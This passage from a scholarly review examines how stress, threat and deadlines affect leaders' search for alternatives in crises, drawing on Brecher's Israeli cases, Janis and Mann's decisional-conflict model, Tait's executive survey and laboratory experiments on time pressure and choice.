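Three hypotheses about considering alternatives did hold. Leaders spent a substantial part of their time searching for alternatives, and they considered more of them when they relied more on group problem-solving. They also weighed alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level and less carefully when it became intense. This inverted U, which appears here again, is hard to reconcile with the failed hypotheses, because one would expect less careful leaders to assess consequences badly too. The two results might still be compatible, because Brecher counted a hypothesis as failed even if only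 one of the crises contradicted it. Premature closure could therefore have occurred in one crisis, 1967 or 1973, and not in the other.

Other supported hypotheses predict effects similar to those George describes. As stress rose, leaders felt a greater need for information and drew more on their own past experience. They also became more rigid and less open to new information, and thought more about the immediate future than the distant one. Of the five kinds of narrowing, Israel's leaders clearly showed a shorter time horizon, but they did not consistently decide in smaller groups or choose hastily.

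### New choices under the highest stress

Brecher also compared the decisions themselves across five phases of stress. The table shows how many had no precedent in Israel's earlier crises, and how many the leaders reached by routine, rational calculation or what he called affective evaluation, in which feelings carried more weight.

| Stress phase | Decisions | Without precedent | Routine | Rational | Affective |
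|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Higher | 11 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Highest | 12 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Declining | 20 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

According to George's summary, people under acute stress fall back on familiar solutions. But Israel's leaders made more unprecedented choices as stress rose, even though past experience was a main consideration in half of their decisions at peak stress. They seem to have used history mainly to work out what was happening or to avoid repeating something. An unprecedented choice does not prove that leaders searched widely for alternatives, however. The decision not to strike first in 1973 counts as unprecedented, and a cabinet can reach a new decision after looking at only one proposal. Leaders at peak stress also faced problems they had never met at the lowest level of stress.

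The 1967 decisions give better evidence of leaders searching for information. Israel's leaders were very worried, but twice in late May they put off the decision on war to find out what the United States would do. They first sent the foreign minister, Abba Eban, to Washington and waited for his report. Then they sent Meir Amit, the head of the foreign intelligence service.

The Israeli leaders' worst lapse came when stress was low. In early October 1973, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, they postponed further discussion until the 7th, and the attack came on the 6th. Brecher lists the reasons for the delay as past experience, the cost of mobilizing and a "rooted belief". The leaders failed to check a comfortable assumption because they were not alarmed enough, as the inverted U predicts at low stress.

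The phases are ordered by intensity, which for 1973 is not chronological order. The highest phase ran from 6 to 9 October and the "rising" phase from 10 to 20 October. By the rising phase, the leaders had been fighting a war for days, knew more about the enemy and had probably slept badly. If they decided differently in the two phases, the cause could be lower stress, experience, fatigue or a different decision, namely when to cross the Suez Canal. The two coders also knew how each episode had ended, and hindsight can make a successful decision look more rational than it was.

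Brecher drew almost forty new hypotheses from the two crises. He proposed that leaders search for more options as stress rises, but evaluate them most carefully as stress declines, especially when time is not pressing. If he is right, a group at the height of a crisis may have plenty of proposals but too little patience to examine them, a problem researchers would miss if they only counted options.

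### The other volumes, and George's objection

Brecher's full study of Israel, written with Benjamin Geist, was one of several books from the International Crisis Behavior project. Avi Shlaim wrote about American decisions during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, Alan Dowty about American decisions in three Middle East crises, and Karen Dawisha about the Soviet leadership before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. George read these volumes as showing that decision-making stayed acceptable or even improved under stress.

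But he also objected that the books gave no way to tell moderate stress from acute stress, and good performance counts against the older view only if the stress was acute. Brecher's "highest" phase does not show that it was, because "highest" means only the highest stress that Israel's leaders reached in those two crises, which may have been well below the level at which thinking deteriorates.

Better measures would be hard to obtain. George mentions signs that researchers have proposed, including flustered or faster speech, bodily tension, irritability and withdrawal. He doubts that anyone could validate them across large numbers of people, and thinks doing so for a single known individual is only somewhat more feasible. Cabinet minutes also rarely record these signs.

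### Does authority move upwards?

The simulation and the Israeli cases conflict most directly over centralization. In another essay in Boin's collection, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin argue that researchers have used that term for several different shifts. Decisions may pass to a handful of executives, from local to national government, or to a strong leader with emergency powers, and one of these shifts can happen without the others. The three also distinguish strategic decisions, which set the general course of a response, from operational decisions about carrying it out. Junior people on the scene sometimes make strategic decisions.

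In some of their examples, pressure moved authority downwards. During riots in the Netherlands in the early 1980s, a police commander who needed reinforcements was supposed to go through the mayor, the provincial governor and the Home Office. This took too long, so commanders called other forces directly and obtained permission afterwards. In December 1975, South Moluccan militants were already holding hostages on a train when others seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The ministers' crisis centre was overloaded, and the city's mayor took a prominent part in handling the second siege, although official plans assigned this to national judicial authorities.

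In the first case the cause was time pressure at the scene, and in the second it was overload at the top. Hermann expected a shortage of time to move decisions up to the highest officials. The Dutch cases suggest that it can also move them down, when the people at the scene cannot wait for an answer.

International crises contain such episodes too. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a local commander's improvisation led to the shooting down of an American U-2 over Cuba, which affected the whole confrontation. A historian who studied only the leaders' inner circles would miss that decision. Another example, from October 1973, is less convincing. President Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and left much of the Middle East crisis to Henry Kissinger, including the idea of a nuclear alert. 't Hart and his colleagues count this as decentralization, but power had passed from a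 president to a single adviser, so the group making decisions was still very small.

They also point to decisions not to act, which leave little trace. At the start of the missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, remarked that it hardly mattered whether a Soviet missile hit the United States from Moscow or from Cuba. If his view had won, Washington might have deliberately done nothing. Instead, the group came to share one view of the threat, and that definition of the problem ruled out doing nothing before the group began comparing responses, even though most accounts treat the crisis as a model of wide search for options.

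The essay shows that crises do not always centralize authority. Its examples were chosen to illustrate each pattern and are not a count of cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often authority disperses. Many of them are riots, accidents and a disaster at a football stadium, where police and rescuers on the ground have to act at once. A cabinet choosing between a blockade and an air strike is in a different position, and Hermann's result may still hold for it.

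When authority does contract, leaders may also be less well informed. In a 1963 article, which Boin also reprinted, Hermann proposed that leaders under stress use fewer channels to collect and distribute information. His example was General Joffre and the French staff in August 1914, who held to their offensive plan and neglected field commanders trying to warn them that the Germans might surround the army. The simulation later confirmed that the volume of communication within a government rises in a crisis. Both can happen together if more messages pass through fewer channels, and leaders would then have plenty to read but be less likely to hear from someone with a different view.

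### Measures, stress levels or cases?

A larger set of cases gives some support to Hermann's basic idea. Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton compared 81 crises and found that the decision process varied with how much time leaders thought they had and whether the event surprised them. If so, an average over all crises is a poor guide to any one of them, and a study's results will depend on which crises it includes.

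The choice of cases is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Brecher uses the 1967 case to show that a crisis need not involve surprise or a short deadline. It lasted three weeks, and Israel's leaders were willing to wait another week or two before fighting. It would lie near the deliberative corner of Hermann's cube, where he expected agencies to have time to argue over rival proposals. He placed the Berlin blockade, the subject of Shlaim's book, near the reflexive corner because officials had seen it coming. Neither case is a crisis by Hermann's definition, so good deliberation in them does not contradict his account of a crisis.

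The question about options remains open because of differences in measurement. Hermann's evidence conflicted even though it came from the same players in the same game, so more cases would not have resolved the conflict. Brecher recorded whether a choice was new and how leaders reached it, which does not show how many proposals they examined. Neither study directly measured whether anyone checked the reports the options were based on.

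The level of stress might matter as much as the choice of cases, but nobody has measured it well enough to say. October 1973 comes closest to a fair test, because the attack surprised Israel's leaders, threatened the country and left them only hours for their first decisions. They made six important decisions in the next four days. Brecher's list of failed hypotheses does not separate those days from the slower crisis of 1967, so it cannot show whether the leaders stopped searching too early when they had the least time.

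## How do Janis and Mann explain the loss of careful search?

Hermann and Brecher recorded when groups searched well or badly, but their records do not explain why an adviser stops searching. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed an explanation in *Decision Making* (1977). Tait notes in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (1986) that Brecher based his model on theirs. Janis and Mann thought that people search carefully when they are worried, still hope to find a good way out and believe they have time to look for it. People who lose hope behave differently from people who run out of time, although both check less.

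The model starts from *decisional conflict*, in which one person is inclined both to accept and to reject the same course of action. This is separate from disagreement between advisers. The conflict produces stress, which grows with the number and importance of the goals the person expects the decision to leave unfulfilled. When a new threat appears, stress also grows with the person's commitment to the present policy. A president who has publicly promised never to send troops should therefore find bad news from the front harder to bear than one who has made no such promise.

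### Four questions

In the model, a person who learns of a new threat or opportunity in effect asks up to four questions in order. An answer of "yes" or "maybe" leads to the next question, while a "no" ends the sequence and leads to a different pattern of behaviour for each question.

| Question | Answer | Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I don't change? | No | Unconflicted adherence | Carries on as before without looking at alternatives |
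| Are the risks serious if I do change? | No | Unconflicted change | Takes the most obvious alternative without weighing it |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | No | Defensive avoidance | Delays, hands the decision to someone else or talks up one option |
| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | No | Hypervigilance | Glances at the obvious alternatives and seizes the first that promises escape |
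| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | Yes | Vigilance | Searches thoroughly and weighs the consequences before choosing |

People follow the first two patterns when they are not very worried. Israel's leaders in early October 1973 seem to fit unconflicted adherence, because they saw no pressing danger and put off their discussion for a few days. The American officials who released a ready-made cover story for the lost U-2 in 1960 came close to unconflicted change.

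In defensive avoidance, the person is worried but has given up on finding a good answer, so they avoid anything that brings the worry back. One form is procrastination. George describes a policymaker who seizes on the idea that no decision is needed yet, then stops gathering information and planning for what might happen. Another form is *bolstering*, in which people exaggerate the merits of one option and the faults of the rest until the choice feels easy. Subordinates who flatter the leader, or who are just as stressed, can make this worse by agreeing. Janis and Mann's examples of defensive avoidance included Admiral Kimmel, the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

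Janis, in a passage quoted by George, describes the hypervigilant person as close to panic. The person searches frantically, "rapidly shifting back and forth between alternatives", then grabs a hastily contrived solution to get relief.

Janis and Mann associated vigilance with moderate stress, and defective search with very low or very high stress. This is the inverted U again, but with the four questions we can also distinguish a vigilant adviser from a panicking one who sees the same danger. Both have answered "yes" to the two questions about risk, but only the vigilant one believes there is time to deal with it. Hermann had expected much the same of his "innovative" situation.

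### What careful search requires

Janis and Mann defined vigilance by seven criteria. Within the limits of their ability, vigilant deciders:

1. canvass a wide range of alternatives;
2. survey all the objectives that the choice should serve and the values it involves;
3. weigh what they know about the costs, risks and benefits of each alternative;
4. search hard for new information that would help them judge the alternatives;
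5. take correct account of new information and expert judgement, even when it goes against the option they first preferred;
6. re-examine all the known alternatives before the final choice, including those they first thought unacceptable;
7. plan in detail how to carry out the choice, and prepare for the known risks.

Vigilance is a matter of degree, and Janis and Mann suggested that one could rate a decision from zero to ten on each criterion. The standard is demanding. Someone who satisfices, for example, stops at the first acceptable option and may never reach the sixth criterion.

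The criteria also cover some kinds of narrowing better than others. The first would reveal a group that generated few options, and the sixth would reveal one that dropped options too early. The fifth comes closest to requiring a group to check its sources, but it mainly guards against ignoring unwelcome reports. A group can also believe a false report, and no criterion directly requires it to ask where a report came from. The list also doesn't cover how many people the group consults.

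### One decision, three versions

Suppose a neighbouring state has seized a patrol ship and its crew of forty. The government has protested, and the foreign minister has to recommend whether to do more. If the government does nothing more, the neighbour may put the sailors on trial as spies. If the government sends a rescue party, some of the sailors may die and a war may follow. The minister therefore sees serious risks in both keeping and changing the policy.

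In the first version, she believes the neighbour will move the crew inland in six days, which would put them out of reach of a raid. A third country has offered to mediate, so she thinks there may be a better solution than protesting or fighting. She has hope and time, so the model predicts vigilance. She asks for a list of options that includes mediation, a prisoner exchange, sanctions and a blockade of the port as well as the raid. She also tries to find out where the sailors are. On the fourth day she reconsiders the prisoner exchange, which she had dismissed on the first.

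The next version of the case changes only the time she thinks she has. A report arrives that buses will take the crew away at midnight, five hours from now. The offer of mediation still stands, and she still thinks a good solution exists, but she doubts she can find it by midnight. The model predicts hypervigilance. She wavers between an ultimatum and the raid, then settles on the raid because an officer has brought a plan for it to the meeting. Nobody mentions the exchange. The report could be wrong, and the crew might be staying for the full six days, but in her hurry she doesn't ask who saw the buses. A false deadline does as much damage as a real one because, in the model, her response depends on how much time she believes she has.

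In the third version, she has six days again, as in the first, but the mediator withdraws and she concludes that the neighbour will never bargain. Every course now looks bad, so the model predicts defensive avoidance, in which she uses none of that time to search. Instead, she may wait for next week's report, tell the defence minister that this is a military question, or persuade herself that the protests are starting to work.

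If she lost both hope and time, the order of the questions would lead to defensive avoidance, because the question about hope comes before the one about time. But with a midnight deadline she could not procrastinate. George notes that people may turn to bolstering when a strict deadline demands action, so she might choose the raid and play down its dangers. To an outsider, this would look almost the same as the hypervigilant version.

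More time would probably improve the decision of a minister who thinks she has only until midnight, but it would do little for one who has given up on finding a better option. That minister needs a reason to think one exists, such as a new mediator.

Like George's scheme, the four questions do not account for a minister who has hope and time but is too tired to read the reports properly. They also describe only one person, whose colleagues may answer them differently. Tait doubted that one person's level of stress determines how carefully a decision is made when several people share responsibility for it.

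### What the model rested on

Janis and Mann developed the model from research on how people respond to warnings of disasters such as floods, tornadoes, air raids and serious illness. They then extended it to any decision in which the person foresees at least one mildly worrying consequence, including routine decisions by executives. In a review of the book, Aldag objected that almost all the cases with solid evidence involved far more stress than managers usually face. An international crisis is probably closer to the original cases than a routine meeting is, but its leaders, unlike someone fleeing a flood, are usually deciding about other people's safety as well as their own.

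The laboratory evidence was indirect. In a 1969 experiment, Mann, Janis and a colleague told students to choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise. The students' heart rates were highest when they announced their decisions and fell when they learned that they would be spared. Janis and Mann took this as evidence that having to decide is itself stressful, but Tait thought that the students might simply have dreaded the taste or the noise. Two other experiments recorded the pulse continuously while people chose between disliked foods or between drug doses with unpleasant side effects. Signs of stress began to fall before the participants learned that they would be spared, so relief cannot fully explain the fall. But stress kept rising for a time after they had chosen, which is odd if the choice was the main source of stress.

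Janis and Mann admitted that nobody had designed any of the existing studies as a decisive test. By 1986, Tait could find only one attempt to test the model itself. Perry, Lindell and Green had interviewed 230 people living at three distances from Mount St Helens while it was threatening to erupt. They expected people who lived closer to perceive more risk and to be less likely to carry on as usual. But the three groups perceived about the same risk, which left nothing to compare. The researchers still claimed support for the model because everyone seemed worried and was looking for information. Tait reasonably rejected this, because a study without a less worried group cannot show that worry made people search.

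### Executives choosing where to build

Tait's own test used decisions about where to open or expand factories. In 1984 Tait sent questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan. Of the 438 that replied, 263 had recently made such a decision or were planning to. Executives reported how much stress and time pressure they had felt, how risky the decision had seemed and how important it was. Tait added the four answers to measure stress and divided the respondents into three groups of roughly equal size. Four more questions measured vigilance. The table gives the averages for the 175 people who answered every question the comparison required. The first two rows are counts and the last two are ratings, with higher numbers meaning more thorough work.

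| Measure of vigilance | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Features of the sites researched, such as wage rates | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| Estimating risks and costs | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| Re-examining alternatives | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

Only the first row gives the predicted curve any statistical support, and that support is weak. Moderately stressed executives considered about half a site more than those under low stress and three-quarters of a site more than those under high stress. A difference this large would arise by chance about eight times in a hundred, which is above the usual cutoff of five. The second row has the same shape, but the answers varied so much within each group that the differences may be due to chance. The last two rows contradict the model, because executives under the highest stress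 were the most likely to estimate risks and to re-examine the alternatives.

Even these results are uncertain. Only five of Tait's 24 significance tests came out positive, and Tait warned that two or three would do so by chance. The executives were also recalling their feelings and methods up to five years later, and those whose plant had done badly may have remembered the original decision as more stressful than it was.

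The direction of causation is also unclear. High stress may have cut the search short, but an executive may also have felt stressed because he or she could find only two suitable sites. Tait also suggested that some of the most stressed executives were brooding rather than evaluating, and kept returning to alternatives that had no merit. If so, a high rating for re-examination does not always indicate a better decision.

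The test also left out much of what distinguishes the model. Tait had asked a fifth question about stress, whether the executives had lacked confidence at the start that they could find the best solution, which is close to Janis and Mann's question about hope. Tait dropped it from the scale because the answers had almost no correlation with answers to the other four questions. Time pressure stayed in, but only as one part of a single stress score. The results therefore cannot show what happens when people lose only hope or only time. The study tests the simpler claim that search is best at moderate stress, and perhaps only over a narrow range, because what an executive calls "high" stress may be well below what Janis and Mann had in mind. George made a similar objection to Brecher's "highest" phase.

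Brecher proposed after the Israeli cases that leaders look for more options as stress rises but evaluate them most carefully as it declines. Tait's executives, if anything, did the reverse, since those under the most stress considered fewer sites but examined them more. Factories and wars differ in many ways, so neither pattern refutes the other. But both studies suggest that stress affects how people search for options differently from how they evaluate them, and a single score for "vigilance" would not show this difference.

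### Do careful procedures bring better outcomes?

Janis and Mann expected vigilant decisions to turn out better on average. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) tested this claim in *Decision Making during International Crises* by examining how American presidents made decisions in nineteen crises from 1945 to 1975. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, roughly failures to meet the seven criteria. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the decision process had many symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

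Having outside experts rate the outcomes was a sensible precaution, because people who have just scored a decision as careless will be inclined to rate its outcome as bad. But hindsight may have influenced the historical accounts the researchers used, as it may have influenced Brecher's coders. Some crises are also harder than others. An opponent who attacks without warning leaves little time for deliberation and little chance of a good result, so hurried decisions and bad outcomes would occur together even if careful procedure made no difference.

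In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) criticized the study using its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence about the crisis made the sources behind the original scores appear incomplete. He also questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for judging the quality of a decision. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their work in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

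Rescoring one of the nineteen crises would probably not remove the overall relationship. Welch's point about sources is more serious. If new documents can change historians' picture of the crisis they know best, the scores for less familiar crises are presumably less reliable.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, later found a similar result using different cases. They coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes. Better information processing again went with better results for national interests and less conflict. The earlier finding is therefore less likely to be due to a few misjudged cases, but it is still unclear how much hindsight influenced the case studies.

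But Schafer and Crichlow also found that features of the situation had very little effect on how well groups processed information. To the extent that those features capture danger and deadlines, this finding counts against Janis and Mann's model, which begins with them. Janis used the term groupthink for a close-knit group's habit of putting agreement ahead of critical thinking. Schafer and Crichlow's earlier article, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), traced the errors in the original nineteen crises to causes such as closed-mindedness and the lack of any tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure. How carefully a group searches may therefore depend on how well it is run, whether or not it is under pressure.

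### Hurried search without panic

Janis and Mann classed hypervigilance as a defective way of making decisions. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas challenged this in *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), using a simulated naval task in which people had to identify contacts on a radar screen. Participants who used a hypervigilant procedure, scanning selectively and deciding quickly without a full review, did better than those who worked through the information systematically.

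The result contradicts Janis and Mann less than it first appears to. Their hypervigilance combines hurried search with a state close to panic, and someone told to scan quickly does not necessarily panic. The task also suits speed, because each contact has a correct identity, the same kinds of clue recur, and a slow answer may be useless. A minister choosing between a blockade and an air strike has no such familiar clues, and must also think of options that nobody has yet proposed.

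The experiment's main lesson for crisis groups is that the right amount of search depends on the task. A short routine may work well for an officer watching a radar screen, but a cabinet that followed one could miss the only option that would have avoided a war. The seven criteria include an allowance for limits on people's abilities, but no standard for how much search is enough when further search has drawbacks. Tait also noticed this gap.

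### The problem of circularity

Most of the evidence on the model has the same problem as the inverted U, which is that historians tend to infer the stress from the bad decisions it is supposed to explain. The problem is worse because Janis and Mann's four defective patterns are hard to distinguish by the seven criteria, as Tait pointed out. For example, unconflicted adherence differs from defensive avoidance on only one of them. Israel's postponed discussion in October 1973 looks like adherence if the ministers felt safe, but it would be procrastination if they suspected an attack and could not face the thought. The minutes might read the same either way, yet a stronger warning might have roused ministers who felt safe but driven frightened ones further into avoidance. Tait concluded that the theory might be untestable, since experimenters cannot ethically create extreme stress and people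 who are deceiving themselves make poor witnesses.

In *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* (2022), the American naval officer Noel Sawatzky finds the theory circular. Janis and Mann trace leaders' stress to deliberating about the decision, then use that stress to explain what goes wrong with the deliberation. Sawatzky therefore measures stress separately, through the cognitive complexity of American leaders during two early Cold War crises. Suedfeld and Tetlock applied the same kind of measure to the messages of 1914 and 1962. If complexity drops before signs of avoidance or panic appear, researchers have some evidence of stress without inferring it from the bad decision.

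This improves on working backwards from the outcome, but it depends on complexity falling when stress rises. *Complexity under stress*, which draws on four decades of such research, notes that complexity sometimes increases under high stress instead. Guttieri and colleagues found that it stayed moderate among Kennedy's advisers during a stressful crisis. A high score could mean that leaders were calm, or that they were frightened and working hard. The measure also partly overlaps with what it is meant to explain. Someone who considers several sides of an issue and connects them already meets part of the second and third criteria, so low complexity may be an early sign of poor deliberation rather than of its cause.

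Researchers can avoid this circularity more cleanly by setting the level of threat or the deadline before anyone starts deciding. The psychologist Giora Keinan, for example, warned some participants that they might receive electric shocks. Laboratory experiments allow this, but only with threats much milder than war.

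## What do deadlines and threat do to search in experiments?

Some experimenters threaten one set of people but not a similar set. Others give some participants a deadline and let the rest take as long as they like. Most participants are students, and the deadlines allow them only seconds or minutes.

### Threat without a deadline

Keinan's 1987 experiment comes closest to measuring premature closure directly. With no time limit, 101 undergraduates solved multiple-choice analogies of the type "ship is to harbour as aeroplane is to what?" They called up the possible answers one at a time on a computer, so Keinan could see which ones they looked at and in what order. Some participants expected electric shocks they had some control over, some expected shocks they had no control over, and the rest expected no shocks.

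The threatened participants were more likely to answer before seeing all the alternatives, and they skipped around among them instead of going through them in order. The way people scanned the alternatives was related to how often they answered correctly. Having some control over the shocks made no difference.

Nobody was short of time, so threat alone can apparently produce premature closure. This seems to conflict with Janis and Mann's model, which predicts that worried people who still have hope and time will be vigilant. The model could still hold if the participants felt rushed because they wanted to finish before a shock came, but that would need separate evidence of how much time they thought they had.

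The experiment covers only one kind of narrowing, choosing before examining every option. Keinan supplied a complete list of answers, so the results can't show whether threat makes people think of fewer options. The threat was also only a distraction from the problem for participants who could do nothing about the shocks. Laycock sees this weakness in threat experiments generally.

Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave Keinan's analogies to 61 students but measured the stress already in their lives. The more anxious the students felt, the worse they did. Distressing life events were less consistently related to their performance. Among students who paid little attention to their bodily sensations, such events had little relation to how well they decided or what strategy they used. These results fit George's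 view of stress as a person's own response. But students may also have become anxious because they were doing badly on the analogies.

### Faster, then narrower, then a different rule

A person can cope with a deadline in three ways: working faster, skipping the less important information (*filtering*), or switching to a simpler rule for choosing. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, examined which of these methods people use and whether they use them in a particular order.

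They gave 16 students at Duke University forty choices, each among four gambles. A gamble paid between one cent and $9.99, depending on which of four outcomes occurred, and each outcome had the same probability in all four gambles. Boxes on a computer screen covered the numbers, and a box opened only while the student held the mouse pointer on it. The students had no time limit on half the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. In pilot tests without a limit, people had taken about 50 seconds per choice. A further experiment, with ten students, used a limit of 25 seconds. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for choices without a limit.

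| Measure | 15-second limit | 25-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Seconds spent on each box | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% |
| Comparing gambles one outcome at a time | Slightly more | No change |

The screen held twenty boxes, so students who opened about seventeen could not have seen every number. With a 25-second limit, students worked faster and perhaps filtered a little. With a 15-second limit, they worked faster still, clearly filtered, and began to switch rules. Payne and colleagues suggested that people speed up first, then filter, and change their rule only when speeding up and filtering are not enough.

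That order is a reasonable guess, but it comes from comparing two small experiments with different students, and nobody watched one person go through all three steps. The evidence for the last step is also weaker than for the others. One measure of the change in rule narrowly missed statistical significance, although another reached it.

A simpler rule matters when it leads to a different choice, as it can in one of the experiment's sets of gambles. The columns give the payoff in dollars for each outcome, and the last column gives the average payoff, weighted by probability.

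| Gamble | 3% outcome | 2% outcome | 9% outcome | 86% outcome | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.41 | 8.39 | 7.43 | 7.76 | 7.67 |
| B | 8.99 | 7.29 | 2.05 | 7.78 | 7.29 |
| C | 1.48 | 3.53 | 1.79 | 7.06 | 6.35 |
| D | 1.21 | 2.09 | 0.81 | 7.88 | 6.93 |

The thorough method uses all twenty numbers, multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. For gamble A this gives 0.03 × 5.41 + 0.02 × 8.39 + 0.09 × 7.43 + 0.86 × 7.76, or about $7.67, the best of the four. A hurried person might look only at the most likely outcome and choose D, the gamble with the highest payoff for that outcome. This takes just eight numbers, the four probabilities and four payoffs, but D pays only 12 cents more than A in the likely case, far less in every other case, and 74 cents less on average.

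A cabinet uses the same shortcut when it compares plans only on the assumption it considers most likely, such as that the opponent will back down. It may then choose a plan that works slightly better if the opponent does back down but much worse if he does not.

Another shortcut, *elimination by aspects*, gives the right answer here. The person starts with the most likely outcome, drops every gamble that pays less than some cutoff, and repeats this with the next most likely outcome until one gamble is left. With a cutoff of $5, all four gambles pass on the 86% outcome and only A passes on the 9% outcome, so the person reads twelve numbers. How much a deadline harms a decision therefore depends on which simple rule the person uses.

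### A quick look at everything

Payne and colleagues also compared the rules in a computer simulation, using 200 random problems for each combination of conditions. They counted each step, such as reading a number, multiplying or comparing, as one operation. To simulate time pressure, they stopped a rule after a fixed number of operations. In the table, 1 means as good as the thorough method with unlimited time, and 0 means no better than a random choice. The figures are for problems in which some outcomes were much more likely than others and one option could be worse than another in every respect.

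| Rule | No limit | Stopped after 50 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh every payoff by its probability | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Add the payoffs and ignore the probabilities | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Take the best payoff on the most likely outcome | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing: take the first option that clears every cutoff | 0.31 | 0.23 |

When it has to stop early, the thorough method does worse than every other method except satisficing, because it has fully evaluated only one or two options and may have collected no information on the rest. Elimination by aspects is hardly affected because it uses some information about every option from the start. Satisficing, which George listed among leaders' shortcuts, did poorly even with no time limit.

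Filtering information is therefore different from narrowing options. A group with an hour to decide may do better by comparing all five proposals on the two most important points than by examining one in depth and never reaching the others. Both searches would be poor by Janis and Mann's criteria.

People also learned to cope with the limit. Over the first twenty choices, students with 15 seconds captured about a third of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 63 per cent for students with no limit. Over the last twenty, the figures were 63 per cent with the limit and 61 per cent without it. The hurried students caught up after practising on a few dozen similar problems, which leaders in a crisis rarely get to do.

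Delay can also do harm when there is no fixed deadline, as it did for Kennedy in 1962. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which people lost something by taking longer. Participants told to concentrate on accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those told to concentrate on saving effort, because they were too thorough for the situation. A list of criteria for careful search would not reveal this mistake.

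### Memory, flexibility and appetite for risk

Individual experiments on acute stress often contradict each other. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled 51 experiments, with 2,486 participants, to measure how stress affects three mental abilities that planning depends on: working memory (holding information in mind and updating it), cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or ways of thinking) and inhibition (suppressing a habitual response or ignoring a distraction).

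Stress impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and flexibility by 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people on working memory and the 38th on flexibility. These are modest losses, and the flexibility result comes from only six studies with 280 participants.

However, the loss of working memory was 0.3 standard deviations in tasks that required people to hold a lot in mind, and close to zero in the others. It also increased with the severity of the stressor. An adviser comparing several plans against several objectives has to hold a lot in mind, so the average may understate the effect on the most important part of the work. Writing the comparison down would presumably help.

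Stress made people better at one part of inhibition, holding back a habitual response, but worse at another, ignoring irrelevant information. This may be why it had no reliable overall effect on inhibition. The second effect would matter in a crisis, when irrelevant reports arrive along with important ones. But Dang (2017) argued in a commentary, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, that the split depended on putting several tasks into the wrong category. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research. The finding on flexibility is also open to question, because a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found that stress briefly made people better at switching between tasks.

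Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 32 studies of choices under uncertainty. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a later paper on stress and mental control, reports that Starcke and Brand found significant effects of stress only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. One possible reason is that stress makes immediate rewards more attractive. Another is that people under stress choose unsystematically, without considering all the options, as Keinan had observed.

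In later studies, stress did not always increase risk-taking. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists studies in which stress made men more daring and women more cautious, others in which it made men more cautious, and others in which it made no difference. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants took fewer risks just after stress. The safe choice was a certain win, while the risky one required them to choose between different odds, so they may have been avoiding effort rather than risk.

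That explanation would fit the model in *Stress potentiates decision biases* (Yu, 2016), in which stress moves people from slow deliberation towards fast and effortless rules. If it is right, stress could make leaders either bolder or more timid, depending on which course takes the least thought. In a crisis, this may be the one for which the armed forces already have a plan.

Laboratory studies have not found the shorter time horizon that George and Brecher reported. Economists and psychologists often measure something similar by asking people to choose between a small sum now and a larger sum later. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 studies of how stress affects such choices and found that it made no difference. Preferring €20 now to €40 next month may have little to do with whether a minister thinks about next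 year's alliances, but the finding weakens the idea that stress shortens everyone's horizon by some general mechanism.

People may also respond differently to the same stressful situation. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a *challenge*, in which someone finds a situation demanding but feels able to cope, from a *threat*, in which the demands seem greater than the person's resources. The experimenters induced one state or the other by giving participants encouraging or discouraging feedback. People often estimate an unknown number by starting from one they know and adjusting it, and threatened participants adjusted less. The distinction between challenge and threat is close to Janis and Mann's question about hope, and it may help explain why experiments that simply compare "stress" with "no stress" disagree.

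### A deadline in the meeting

The experiments so far tested people deciding alone. In a group, a deadline affects what members say to one another as well as what each of them reads.

Janice Kelly and Joseph McGrath found in 1985 that four-person groups with short time limits worked faster but produced lower-quality work. The groups then tended to keep their original pace when the time limit changed. If crisis groups do the same, one that starts with a deadline of a few hours might keep deciding hastily after it has gained several days. Members who notice the extra time could prevent this by agreeing to restart the discussion.

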